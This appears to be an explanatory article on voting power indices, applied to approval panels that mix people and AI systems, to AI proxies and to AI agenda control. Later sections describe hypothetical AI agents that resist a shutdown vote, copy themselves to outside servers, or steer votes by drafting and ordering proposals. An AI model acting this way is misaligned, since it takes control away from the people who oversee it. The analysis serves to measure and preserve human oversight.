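Felsenthal and Machover argue that the two indices measure different things. The Penrose–Banzhaf measure quantifies *I-power*, a voter's influence over whether a proposal passes. The Shapley–Shubik index is meant to quantify *P-power*, the share of a fixed prize that a voter can expect to receive when the winning side divides it.

I-power suits voters who care about policy and vote according to their opinion of the proposal. The result affects everyone, including those who opposed it. P-power suits voters who care about office or money and bargain over who will be on the winning side. It also requires enforceable deals, so Felsenthal and Machover consider it inapplicable to secret ballots, where nobody can check that the others voted as promised.

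For example, if three people with one vote each switch from majority rule to unanimity, each person's Penrose–Banzhaf measure falls from 1/2 to 1/4. Their Shapley–Shubik shares remain 1/3, because shares always add up to 1 and so cannot all fall when everyone loses power.

The Penrose–Banzhaf measure is therefore the better choice for questions about control over decisions. The sociologist James Coleman made much the same argument in 1971, writing that the usual problem is to control what a group does, and that the consequences of its action are seldom a prize for the winners to divide. Felsenthal and Machover also cite some supporting evidence from a study by Dennis Leech of large companies with a few big shareholders and many small ones. The Banzhaf index matched expert opinion about the big shareholders' power much better than the Shapley–Shubik index did.

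The Shapley–Shubik index makes more sense when, say, parties in a coalition government share out ministries. Felsenthal and Machover have doubts even there, because no generally accepted theory predicts how more than two parties will bargain.

Coleman also divided I-power into two parts. The power to prevent action is the probability that a voter is pivotal, given that the proposal passes. The power to initiate action is the same probability, given that the proposal fails. The furniture maker's owners can vote in eight ways, of which three pass the proposal and five defeat it.

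| | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to prevent action | 3/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Power to initiate action | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |

Ana could have stopped every proposal that passed, but she could have rescued only three of the five that failed. The combined figure of 3/4 does not show that she has a veto.

### The axioms behind the indices

Mathematicians often justify an index by listing properties, called axioms, that any reasonable index should have, and proving that only one formula has them all. *The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power* (Abizadeh and Vetta, 2022) requires any measure of voting power to meet two basic conditions. First, it must depend on voters' positions under the rule and not on their names, so Ben and Cleo must have equal power. Second, a voter must have zero power if and only if they are never pivotal, and adding such a voter, called a dummy, must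 leave everyone else's power unchanged.

Luxembourg was a dummy in the European Community's Council of Ministers from 1958 to 1972. France, Germany and Italy had 4 votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had 2 each, Luxembourg had 1, and a proposal needed 12 votes to pass. The other members' votes in favour always added up to an even number, so they could never total exactly 11, the only case in which Luxembourg's vote would have been decisive. Its Penrose–Banzhaf measure was 0, compared with 3/16 for Belgium and 5/16 for France.

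Both indices meet the two basic conditions and a third, called the transfer axiom. Suppose one rule requires Ana and Ben to agree, and another requires Ana and Cleo to agree. If a proposal only has to satisfy *either* rule, it needs Ana and one other owner, as in the original example. If it has to satisfy *both*, it needs all three. The transfer axiom requires each person's power under "either" plus their power under "both" to equal the sum of their power under the two separate rules.

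| Penrose–Banzhaf measure | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben must agree | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Ana and Cleo must agree | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Either rule | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Both rules | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Ana's total is 1 for each pair of rules, and Ben's and Cleo's totals are 1/2 each. The Shapley–Shubik index gives different numbers but the same totals.

The indices differ in the total power they assign to voters, which is always 1 for Shapley–Shubik but for Penrose–Banzhaf depends on how often voters are pivotal under the rule. In 1979, Pradeep Dubey and Shapley derived the Banzhaf version from axioms in *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index*. Axioms cannot settle which index to use, because whether power should always add up to 1 depends on whether we are measuring influence or shares of a prize.

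The Penrose–Banzhaf measure of a voting bloc can also differ from the sum of its members' individual measures. Under the 1958 rule, the measures of France, Germany and Belgium added up to 0.8125. If the three countries had always voted together, their joint measure would have been 0.75.

### Paradoxes of membership and veto power

Counterintuitively, a voter can gain power when their share of the votes falls. If another country with 1 vote had joined the Council in 1958 and the quota had stayed at 12, the others could have reached 11 without Luxembourg. Luxembourg's share would have fallen from 1/17 to 1/18, while its power would have risen from 0 to 6/64. This paradox is harmless, because Luxembourg really would have gained influence.

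A more troubling paradox comes from New York State, where a 1967 court ruling requires counties that use weighted voting to match each representative's power, and not just their weight, to population. Ontario County has 21 representatives, and some of its decisions require three-quarters of the votes. For these decisions, de Raaij and colleagues searched for the weights that best matched Banzhaf shares to population. The weights they found gave every representative almost exactly the right Banzhaf share, but they also gave the town of Victor, with 14.1 percent of the people, 26.5 percent of the votes. Anyone with more than 25 percent can block such a decision, so Victor would have a veto, while the next largest town, with 12.6 percent of the people, would not.

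A veto seldom changes the result because independent coin tosses rarely produce a three-quarters majority. When ten committee members must all agree, each has a veto but is pivotal only when the other nine all vote yes, which happens one time in 512. If people instead voted yes 90 percent of the time, each member would be pivotal 39 percent of the time.

De Raaij and colleagues propose replacing the fair coin with one that comes up yes as often as the quota requires, which is 75 percent of the time in Victor's case. In tests on New York counties, this brought weights much closer to population. Abizadeh and Vetta tested measures against five conditions about veto holders. The Penrose–Banzhaf measure failed four and the Shapley–Shubik index failed two. Their own measure, which gives partial credit for outcomes with surplus votes, met all five.

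Coleman's power to prevent action avoids the problem more simply, since it is always 1 for anyone with a veto. An evaluator who wants to know whether people can still stop something should report this measure separately.

### The cost of exact calculation

With three voters, every split is easy to list by hand, and a computer can do it for about 30. Each extra voter doubles the number of splits, so for the 188 countries that belonged to the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in 2016, this method would require listing about 2 × 10⁵⁶ splits for each country. Researchers have proved that calculating either index exactly is among the hardest kinds of counting problem, so there is probably no method that is fast in every case.

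Most real voting rules are much easier because their weights are whole numbers of moderate size. The standard method, dynamic programming, counts how many coalitions have each total weight without listing the coalitions. To calculate Ana's power, for example:

1. Start with the empty coalition, which has a total of 0.
2. Add Cleo. Each existing coalition can include her or not, so the totals are now 0 and 1.
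3. Add Ben. The totals are now 0, 1, 49 and 50, with one coalition for each.
4. Count the coalitions that Ana would turn from losing to winning, which are those with totals from 1 to 50. There are three out of four, so her power is 3/4.

Grouping coalitions by their total saves no work with three voters, but in a large assembly a huge number of coalitions share the same total, and the computer needs only one table entry for all of them. Kurz builds the table once with every voter in it, then removes one voter at a time. The Shapley–Shubik index takes longer to calculate because the table must also record how many members each coalition has.

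| Method | Size it can handle |
|---|---|
| Listing every split | About 30 voters |
| Dynamic programming, Penrose–Banzhaf | 188 IMF members in under 3 seconds; an estimated 8 minutes for 1,000 members |
| Dynamic programming, Shapley–Shubik | 188 IMF members in under 7 minutes; an estimated 4 days for 1,000 members |
| Sampling | Any number of voters, with some error |

Kurz obtained these times for dynamic programming on a laptop processor, and newer methods should be faster. Kakimura and Terai use the fast Fourier transform to multiply polynomials. For 1,000 voters and a quota of 1 million, this cuts the calculation of the Penrose–Banzhaf measure from roughly a billion steps to roughly 20 million, ignoring constant factors. Aziz and Paterson (2008) show in *Computing voting power in easy weighted voting games* that large weights are also manageable when only a few different values occur.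 The Security Council has only two kinds of member, so a pocket calculator is enough to work out its figures.

Sampling is the alternative when weights are large and varied. The evaluator draws random orderings of the voters and records how often each voter is pivotal. Ushioda, Tanaka and Matsui (2021), in *Monte Carlo Methods for Calculating Shapley-Shubik Power Index in Weighted Majority Games*, give the number of draws that is always enough for one voter:

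draws = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the largest acceptable error and δ is the chance of exceeding it. An error of at most 0.01 with 95 percent confidence takes 18,445 draws, regardless of the number of voters. Keeping the estimates for all 188 IMF members within that error at once takes about 44,600 draws. Ushioda and colleagues reduce this to about 19,100 by using each draw to learn about several voters. This works because if a voter is pivotal in some ordering, any heavier voter would be pivotal if the two swapped places.

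An error of 0.01 is too large to be useful for a nonpermanent member of the Security Council, whose Shapley–Shubik share is 0.0019. Reducing the error to 0.0001 takes 10,000 times as many draws, or about 184 million. For the Penrose–Banzhaf measure, *Approximation of Banzhaf indices and its application to voting games* (2018) gives a formula that needs fewer draws when a voter's power is known to be small. If that power is at most 0.005, about 41,000 draws give an error of 0.001, compared with 1.8 million under the general formula.

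For most committees, the calculation takes little compute, and the evaluator needs only the voting rule. Voting power is therefore easier to measure than influence over people's choices, which takes an experiment to measure.

### What the indices leave out by design

Felsenthal and Machover call what these indices measure *a priori* voting power, the power that comes from the voting rule alone. They compare equal voting power to equality before the law, which does not make people equally successful. Two countries with the same number of votes can differ greatly in diplomatic skill, and how easily one persuades the other depends on how strongly each feels about the issue.

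Some political scientists conclude that the indices are useless for studying real institutions. Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis pointed out that the European Commission draws up the proposals on which the Council votes. Axel Moberg, who had practical experience of these negotiations, added that members usually keep talking until nearly everyone agrees, so the vote is often a formality. Felsenthal and Machover reply that the indices are mainly for designing and judging voting rules, and that this should be done without considering who the current members are or what they want. They also think the indices give a baseline for measuring how much preferences and bargaining add to a member's power, and a reasonable estimate of long-run power when nobody knows what future votes will be about.

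The reply is convincing for a constitution but less so for a particular company next month. If Ana and Ben want the same things, Cleo's vote will rarely decide the outcome, although her measure is still 1/4. If only Ben may put proposals to a vote, he has an advantage over Cleo that neither index measures. A bank that could call in the firm's loans and an AI adviser whose recommendations Ana always follows have no voting power, because neither has a vote. The purchasing agent also scores zero, because it spends $120,000 a month without asking the owners to vote.

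## Applying voting power to decisions shared by people and AI systems

Many approval processes are effectively votes, because a rule combines several yes-or-no answers into one. For example, a contract may need two signatures, or an AI check may be able to block a payment. An evaluator who writes such a rule down as a simple game can calculate how much power the people and the AI systems each have, and how changing the software would shift it.

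### Turning an approval process into a simple game

According to the review *Voting Power*, measuring voting power first requires a comprehensive list of the relevant decision makers. The list includes anyone whose yes or no could change the result, whatever their job title. A vendor who can remotely change an AI system's answers is therefore on the list, while a clerk who files the forms is not.

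The evaluator then needs the rule that applies in practice, which may differ from the written one. Suppose two of the furniture maker's three managers must sign any supply contract longer than a year. The firm adds an AI fraud check that can put a contract on hold. The handbook lets managers release a held contract, but the ordering software has no button for it, so the AI has a veto. Later, one manager becomes too busy to reply, and the software counts that manager's silence as approval.

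| Rule | AI check | Each active manager |
|---|---|---|
| As written: two of three managers | 0 | 1/2 |
| The AI can also block | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| The AI can block, and one manager's silence counts as yes | 3/4 | 1/4 |

These are Penrose–Banzhaf measures. Nobody amended the handbook, but the managers' power halved.

Permissions and default settings reveal most of this. Unused override buttons are harder to classify. If managers released none of the last 200 contracts the check held, the check may have been right every time, or the managers may have stopped reviewing them. The evaluator can find out by having the check hold a few sound contracts and seeing whether anyone releases them.

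### When an adviser counts as a voter

An AI system that only gives advice can have more power over the outcome than anyone with a vote. Suppose a panel of seven people needs four yes votes to approve a proposal, and all seven receive the same AI report. In the hypothetical trial of purchasing managers, 70 percent chose a supplier when the AI recommended it, and 30 percent chose it when the AI recommended the rival. If the panel members respond in the same way and otherwise decide independently, the panel approves 87 percent of the proposals that the AI supports and 13 percent of those it opposes. The AI's power over the outcome is the difference, about 0.75. Each member is pivotal with probability 0.19, down from 0.31 without the report.

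An adviser to only one member would have much less power. It would change that member's vote 40 percent of the time, and that vote would be decisive 31.25 percent of the time, so the adviser's power would be 0.4 × 0.3125 = 0.125.

A sensible rule is to list an adviser as a player once its power over the outcome is similar to that of a seat. An adviser whose report goes to all seven members reaches that level when each member is only about 15 percentage points more likely to vote yes after a yes recommendation than after a no. The evaluator has to estimate this gap from a trial, because an adviser that merely predicts how members will vote would also have a record of agreement with them, which is Dahl's problem of the chameleon.

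### A panel with three AI seats

Now suppose copies of one AI model hold three of the seven seats. If everyone votes independently, a seat is pivotal when the other six split three to three. This happens in 20 of 64 cases, so each seat has a measure of 0.3125.

If the three copies always vote alike, the panel really has five voters, one with 3 votes and four with 1 each. Felsenthal and Machover define a voter as a person or a bloc of people who always act as one, so the copies also count as one voter under their theory.

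| People voting yes | Number of ways | Result if the copies vote no | Result if they vote yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Fails | Fails |
| 1, 2 or 3 | 14 | Fails | Passes |
| 4 | 1 | Passes | Passes |

The copies decide the outcome in 14 of 16 cases, or 0.875. A person decides it only when the other three people all vote against the copies, which has a probability of 2/16, or 0.125. On the Shapley–Shubik index, the bloc of copies is pivotal if it joins second, third or fourth of the five voters, so its share is 0.6 and each person's is 0.1. The copies hold 43 percent of the votes in both versions of the panel.

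The bloc's power of 0.875 is slightly less than the total of 0.9375 that the three seats had when they voted separately. Abizadeh and Vetta explain that this is not paradoxical, because members of a bloc lose the freedom to act separately and extra votes on the same side often add little. The people on the panel, however, lose 60 percent of their power.

If one person always votes with the copies, they have four votes and win every time, so each of the other three people has a voting power of zero. If that person adopts the copies' view 80 percent of the time and otherwise decides independently, each of the other three has a voting power of 0.2 × 0.125, or 0.025.

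A developer could easily game this measure by giving the copies different names and listing them as separate voters. This would raise each person's reported power from 0.125 to 0.3125 without changing any decision.

### Real votes are not coin tosses

Identical votes are an extreme case, but human voters are not independent either. If each voter tossed a coin, large electorates would almost always split nearly evenly, and a voter's chance of deciding the result would shrink with the square root of the number of voters. Someone in a state with 100 times as many voters would be only 10 times less likely to decide it.

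Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested the coin-toss model against state results in US presidential elections from 1960 to 2000. The model implies that the winning margin, as a share of the vote, is proportional to the number of voters raised to the power −0.5, but the best-fitting exponent was −0.16. The exponents were also closer to 0 than to −0.5 in elections to the US House, the US Senate and state legislatures, and in European national elections. A voter's chance of being decisive therefore falls almost in proportion to the size of the electorate, so someone in the state with 100 times as many voters is closer to 100 times less likely to be decisive. This undermines Banzhaf's claim that the Electoral College gives voters in large states excessive power.

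The coin-toss model fails because events such as a recession or a scandal shift many voters' opinions in the same direction across a whole region or country. To check this explanation, Gelman and colleagues took presidential votes by congressional district, removed the national swing in each election and shuffled the districts randomly among the states. The exponent became −0.494, almost exactly what the model predicts.

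The main reply is again that the indices describe rules, not behavior. Dennis Leech, whom Gelman and colleagues quote, argues that every combination of votes should count because each voter has a right to vote either way. Gelman and colleagues answer that treating all voters equally does not require treating all combinations as equally likely, and that even a general rule should fit the real world on average. Some experimental evidence supports the indices. In *Standard Voting Power Indices Work*, subjects bargained in supervised chat rooms designed to remove most political forces other than vote trading. Two standard indices reflected the subjects' voting power, while other indices and simple proportions of votes did not. But this shows that the indices work when other influences are absent, and Gelman and colleagues object that those influences are present in real elections.

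I-power under independent voting is a reasonable starting point for comparing rules for a panel that includes AI systems. Even then, the evaluator should not treat copies of the same model as independent, because voters' preferences change from one election to the next, while a shared model, like the quota, stays in place until somebody replaces it.

### How similarly AI systems vote

Research on AI errors gives some idea of how correlated such votes might be. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models in Fermi Estimation* (2026) examined rough numerical estimates by small models. The correlation between errors was about 0.9 for two answers from the same model and about 0.6 for answers from different models.

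*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives a formula for the number of independent votes that *N* correlated ones are worth:

effective votes = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between any two votes. Three votes with a correlation of 0.9 are worth 1.07 independent votes, and three with a correlation of 0.6 are worth 1.36. Adding voters hardly helps, since even 30 votes with a correlation of 0.6 are worth only 1.6.

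Using different models is only a partial remedy. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine AI judges from seven model families and found that together they were worth 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found higher correlations among more accurate models, so the problem may grow as models improve. It also found higher correlations among models with the same developer or base architecture.

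A simple model combines these figures by assuming that the three AI seats vote by one shared coin toss with probability ρ and by separate tosses otherwise. Each person's power on the seven-seat panel is then 0.125ρ + 0.3125(1 − ρ).

| AI seats | Correlation | Each person's power |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 0.31 |
| Different models | 0.6 | 0.20 |
| Same model, separate answers | 0.9 | 0.14 |
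| Always identical | 1 | 0.125 |

The two middle rows are only illustrations, because errors in numerical estimates may be more or less correlated than votes on contracts. An evaluator could measure the correlation directly by giving the AI systems a few hundred past cases.

Correlation also makes it harder to say what a single copy's power is. If the evaluator treats the three identical copies as separate voters, the probability that changing one copy's vote would change the result is 0.25. This is lower than the 0.3125 for independent votes, so the copies appear to lose power by voting together. If copies of one model hold all seven seats, every vote is 7–0 and no single vote is pivotal, although the model decides everything. Beisbart (2007), in *Measuring Influence under Probability Models with Dependent Votes*, attributes an objection of this kind to Moshé Machover.

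*Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gelman, 2003) alternatively defines a voter's power as the difference between how often proposals pass when that voter says yes and how often they pass when the voter says no. Each of the three identical copies scores 0.875 on this measure. But when votes are correlated, the measure also counts coincidental agreement as power. Someone who happened to agree with the copies every time would score as high as they do, even if neither influenced the other.

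*Measuring voting power for dependent voters through causal models* (Bovens and Beisbart, 2011) uses causal information to work out what the outcome would have been if a voter had voted differently, including any effect on other people's votes. An opinion leader can therefore have a lot of power through followers. If the voters are three copies of an AI model, the answer depends on how the vote is changed. Tampering with one copy's vote leaves the other two alone, but retraining the model changes all three, so the relevant player is the model, or whoever can alter it.

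### Decisions with votes to spare

When a panel votes 7–0, 6–1 or 5–2, nobody is pivotal, because the proposal would still pass if any one member had voted the other way. But it seems odd to conclude that nobody had any part in the decision.

Abizadeh and Vetta (2022), in *A Recursive Measure of Voting Power that Satisfies Reasonable Postulates*, set out how their measure gives partial credit in such cases. For a unanimous vote by three people under majority rule, the calculation is:

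1. Change one yes to a no. There are three ways to do this, and each gives a 2–1 vote that still passes.
2. In a 2–1 vote, both people on the winning side are pivotal and get full credit. The person on the losing side gets none.
3. Each person is on the winning side in two of the three altered votes, so their credit for the original 3–0 vote is 2/3.

For bigger majorities, the calculation repeats until it reaches votes in which somebody is pivotal. Each person's power is their average credit over all eight possible votes. A person gets 2/3 in the two unanimous votes, 1 in the four votes where they are in a majority of two, and 0 in the two where they are outvoted. The average is 2/3, whereas the Penrose–Banzhaf measure is 1/2.

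The same method gives these results for the seven-seat panel:

| Measure | Each seat, voting independently | Each person, if the copies vote as one | The three copies as one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penrose–Banzhaf | 0.31 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| Shapley–Shubik | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Recursive | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.925 |

Partial credit suits questions about responsibility, such as who helped to approve a dangerous product. It is less useful for judging whether people can still stop an AI system. After a 7–0 vote with the copies acting as one, each person gets a credit of 0.4, although none of them could have changed the result alone. A developer who wanted to make human oversight look effective would probably choose this measure.

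Pennock and Xia, in *Voting Power, Hierarchical Pivotal Sets, and Random Dictatorships*, take another approach, which measures the power to make *other people* pivotal. Level 1 contains the pivotal voters. Level 2 contains everyone who could change the membership of level 1 by voting differently, level 3 everyone who could change level 2, and so on. For five voters under majority rule, the levels are:

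| Vote | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–2 | The majority | Everyone | The minority |
| 4–1 | Nobody | The majority | Everyone |
| 5–0 | Nobody | Nobody | Everyone |

In a 4–1 vote, for example, one member of the majority could switch sides, making the vote 3–2 and each of the three remaining majority members pivotal.

Pennock and Xia prove that the first level with anyone in it equals the smallest number of voters who could have changed the result together. This is one for a 3–2 vote, two for 4–1 and three for 5–0. Evaluators could similarly count how many *people* would have had to change their votes to reverse a real decision. If the seven-seat panel approves something 5–2 with the votes of the three copies and two people, both people would have had to switch. If it approves something 7–0, all four people would have had to. If the panel had five AI seats and all five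 voted yes, the people could not have changed the result. This count needs no assumptions about probabilities, so it doesn't show how likely people are to change their votes together.

### Votes that people hand to an agent

In *liquid democracy*, voters either cast their own votes or delegate them to someone else, who may pass them on. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* suggests that AI proxies could help citizens respond to a growing number of ballot initiatives.

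An ordinary index counts only whoever finally casts the votes. Zhang and Grossi (2021), in *Power in Liquid Democracy*, adapt the Penrose–Banzhaf measure so that it also covers those who delegate. In their example, four voters have one vote each and a proposal needs three. Suppose the fourth is an AI agent that ends up casting all four votes. It has a measure of 1 on the ordinary index, but the new index takes account of how the votes reached it:

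| Arrangement | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three people delegate directly to the agent | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 1 delegates to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to the agent | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

In the chain, the agent depends on person 3 for nearly all its votes. Person 1 has no power because their vote reaches the agent only if persons 2 and 3 also take part, and then the agent has three votes without it. Similar chains could arise when a person's AI assistant hands a task to another agent, which hands it to a third.

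The index treats the option of withholding a vote as real power. This is reasonable if people review what the agent does and can easily take their votes back. If they have forgotten that they delegated, the ordinary index, which assigns all the power to the agent, is more accurate.

*Measuring a Priori Voting Power* (Colley, Delemazure and Gilbert, 2023) calculates power before anyone knows who will delegate to whom. In one of its models, some voters are proxies and everyone else can vote directly or pick a proxy. As delegation becomes more likely, the proxies gain power and the others lose it. Proxies also have more power when there are fewer of them. By that reasoning, an evaluator should count AI assistants that run the same model and vote alike as one proxy, even if a thousand citizens each have their own.

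### RAND's model of eroding human agency

Moon and Boudreaux (2026) apply related ideas to society as a whole in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, published by the research institute RAND. Their model comes from social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. It describes decisions in terms of *decisive coalitions*, groups whose members can settle a matter together. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. The model has three metrics: how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

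For a yes-or-no panel, an evaluator can get such figures by simple counting:

| Seven-seat panel | Minimal decisive coalitions | Size of the smallest | Made up only of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven people | 35 | 4 | 35 |
| Four people and three independent AI seats | 35 | 4 | 1 |
| Four people and three copies voting as one | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| The same, with one person who always follows the copies | 1 | 1 | 0 |

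(The last two rows count the copies as one member, and the last row also counts their follower as part of them.)

Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways people lose agency. In human disenfranchisement, fewer people take part in decisions. In AI enfranchisement, AI systems gain decision-making power and join the decisive groups. In AI agenda control, AI systems shape which options reach the people who decide. Replacing three people with AI systems, as in the second row, combines the first two.

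The end state is a single minimal coalition that is decisive for all choices. The last row is a small example, since the copies and their follower decide everything. A seven-person panel that required unanimity would also have only one minimal coalition, but it would include all seven people, and each would have a veto. The number of minimal coalitions therefore means little unless the evaluator also looks at who belongs to them.

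In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to leave the end state. The AI systems would have to agree to give power back, people might have lost the necessary skills, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complex. These are claims about the world that need their own evidence, because the mathematics describes only who can decide what.

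Moon and Boudreaux recommend considering a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for high-stakes decisions. Suppose the seven-seat panel, with its copies voting as one, must have at least two people behind every approval. Raising the quota from four votes to five would achieve this, but it would also give the copies a veto, because the four people could no longer approve anything by themselves. Keeping the quota at four and separately requiring two human votes would still let the four people approve decisions without the copies. With this rule, each person's measure rises from 0.125 to 0.25, and the copies' measure falls from 0.875 to 0.625.

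RAND's summary of the model doesn't mention anyone applying it to an institution or dataset. In June 2026, Boudreaux said that he and his colleagues were still developing "agency audits" to assess how new AI models affect human decision-making. He suggested tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide and how many tasks an AI system handles. Collecting these figures would be much easier than listing every decisive coalition in an economy.

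### Decisions that bypass the vote

For a single panel, these measures are easy to calculate. Most of the work is finding out what rule applies in practice and how similarly the AI systems vote. In larger organizations, one group's decision may count as a single vote in another, as when a committee has one vote on a board. An evaluator can sometimes calculate a member's power by multiplying its power within the smaller group by that group's power in the larger one. If three models decide the AI bloc's position by majority, each is pivotal within the bloc half the time. Multiplying 0.5 by the bloc's measure of 0.875 gives each model a measure of about 0.44 on the panel. Randolph, Greenwald and Goktas point out that this shortcut assumes balanced votes, in which one group has enough votes to win whenever the opposing group does not.

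The measures capture a gradual loss of human influence through formal decisions fairly well, provided that evaluators repeat them over the years and update the rule each time. They capture a sudden takeover much less well, because an AI system that copies itself to outside servers or steals money acts without a panel's approval, as does a small group that uses AI to seize a government. Votes may also continue after they no longer affect outcomes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a form of permanent disempowerment in which people keep their formal authority but lose their effective influence.

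Suppose seven people can vote to shut down an AI agent that controls the servers it runs on. On paper, any four of them can pass the vote, so there are 35 minimal winning coalitions made up only of people. If the agent can ignore the vote, a shutdown in practice requires its consent, and no coalition made up only of people is winning. An evaluator who knew this would include the agent as a player with a veto. The voting records would not show this, so the evaluator would have to test whether the agent can resist a shutdown.

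## Measuring control over the agenda

A vote gives people little power if somebody else has already chosen the options. Whoever controls an agenda decides which options people vote on, in what order, and what happens if they reject them all. An AI system without a vote can do all of this, for instance when it shortlists suppliers or drafts a budget.

### Matters that never come to a vote

In his study of New Haven, Dahl judged people's influence partly by how often they got a policy adopted or blocked one. Bachrach and Baratz (1962), in *Two Faces of Power*, objected that people also use power when they uphold values and procedures that keep an issue from being raised. This is the second of Lukes's three dimensions of power. It is hard to observe because, when it works best, there is no decision to study.

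One of their examples is a citizens' commission that never proposed or vetoed anything during the years Dahl studied. Dahl took this as a sign that it had almost no power. Bachrach and Baratz replied that the commission might have been so powerful that the mayor proposed nothing it would dislike. The record of decisions fits both explanations. Such a record can also make someone look more powerful than they are. Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, imagine a president who sends Congress only the bills it is likely to accept. All of them pass, but this does not show that the president has power over Congress.

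Dahl argued in 1958 that researchers could confirm a claim about a hidden elite only by examining a series of actual decisions. Without a rule like this, they could count any committee as all-powerful even if it stayed silent. Baldwin sees the dispute as one about methods, and notes that Bachrach and Baratz criticized only one of the six operational definitions of influence that Dahl used in his study of New Haven.

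Evaluators of AI may be able to run experiments that were impossible in New Haven, where nobody could rerun ten years of politics with a different commission. If an AI system's logs list the options it discarded, an evaluator can put them back and see what people choose.

### A take-it-or-leave-it offer

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) works out how much someone gains from being the only person who can make a proposal. Suppose a company's five directors want to spend $1, $3, $5, $7 and $9 million a year on automation, and the current budget is $2 million. Each director votes for the proposal or the current budget, whichever is closer to the amount they want, and a proposal needs three votes to pass. An AI agent drafts the proposals. It has no vote, and it wants a budget of $10 million.

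If any director could propose an amendment, the budget would be 5, because a majority prefers 5 to any other figure. But if the directors can only accept or reject a single offer, the agent can get 8. The directors who want 7 and 9 prefer 8 to 2. The director who wants 5 is indifferent between them, and Romer and Rosenthal assume that an indifferent voter votes yes, so the offer passes. If indifferent voters voted no, the agent would offer slightly less than 8.

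A director who wants a budget of *m* accepts any increase from the current budget *q* to at most 2*m* − *q*. The agent needs the middle director's vote, so the largest budget it can get is 10 − *q*.

| Current budget | Budgets the agent could get | Result if the agent wants 10 | Shift from open amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 to 8 | 8 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 to 6 | 6 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 only | 5 | 0 |
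| 8 | 2 to 8 | 8 | 3 |

The worse the current budget is for the middle director, the more the agent can demand. So if the company let the agent spend $4 million without asking anyone, the budget would end up at $6 million instead of $8 million. Three directors would be better off, and only the one who wants $9 million would be worse off. Romer and Rosenthal point out that voters can likewise gain when officials may impose some tax without voter approval.

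In the last row, the agent keeps the budget at 8 by proposing nothing. Four of the five directors would like to cut it, but they never get to vote on a cut. The minutes would record no proposal and no vote, even though the agent had used the kind of power that Bachrach and Baratz described.

Romer and Rosenthal assume that the proposer cannot change the default. They suggest testing their model on school budgets in Oregon, where a formula based on each district's spending in 1916 set the amount that officials could raise without a vote. An AI agent might be able to change the default. If it could let the current budget lapse to zero before making its offer, it would get the full $10 million.

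### Choosing the order of votes

The order of votes can also decide the result. Suppose three managers are choosing between suppliers X, Y and Z, with rankings from an example in the teaching slides *Multidimensional Spatial Voting*:

- Manager 1 prefers X, then Y, then Z.
- Manager 2 prefers Z, then X, then Y.
- Manager 3 prefers Y, then Z, then X.

X beats Y by two votes to one, Y beats Z, and Z beats X. With this cycle, whoever arranges the votes can pick the winner:

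| First vote | The winner then faces | Result if managers vote for the one they prefer | Result if they look ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| X or Y | Z | Z | Y |
| Y or Z | X | X | Z |
| X or Z | Y | Y | X |

Managers who look ahead treat the first vote as a choice between final results. In the first row, they know that X would lose to Z in the second vote, while Y would win. Manager 1 therefore votes for Y to avoid Z. Looking ahead changes the result in every row, but each supplier can still win under some order. If the managers' rankings were random, a cycle would occur only one time in 18.

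Cycles become much more common when people vote on several issues at once. Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that if policies have two or more dimensions and each voter prefers policies closer to their own ideal, a series of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other, unless some policy is unbeaten, which almost never happens. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey 1979) extended this to nearly all pairs of policies under the much weaker assumptions that preferences are continuous and no two voters have the same preferences even over a small range. The final policy can even be one that everybody likes less than the original.

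For example, suppose three managers each have $33,000 to spend, and an agent keeps whatever they do not get. It makes three proposals in a row:

| | Manager 1 | Manager 2 | Manager 3 | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $33,000 | $33,000 | $33,000 | $0 |
| First proposal | $49,000 | $50,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Second proposal | $0 | $51,000 | $1,000 | $47,000 |
| Third proposal | $1,000 | $0 | $2,000 | $96,000 |

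Two managers gain at every step, so each proposal passes, but all three end up with almost nothing.

Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, explain that this kind of total control depends on five conditions:

1. The agenda setter knows every voter's preferences.
2. Voters will support an option that they like only slightly better.
3. Voters judge each pair of options on its merits, without looking ahead or making deals.
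4. The current policy can enter at the first vote. If it has to enter last, as parliamentary procedure in Britain and America normally requires, the winner must beat it directly, and the setter can do no better than with a single offer.
5. The setter can add any number of options, however different they are.

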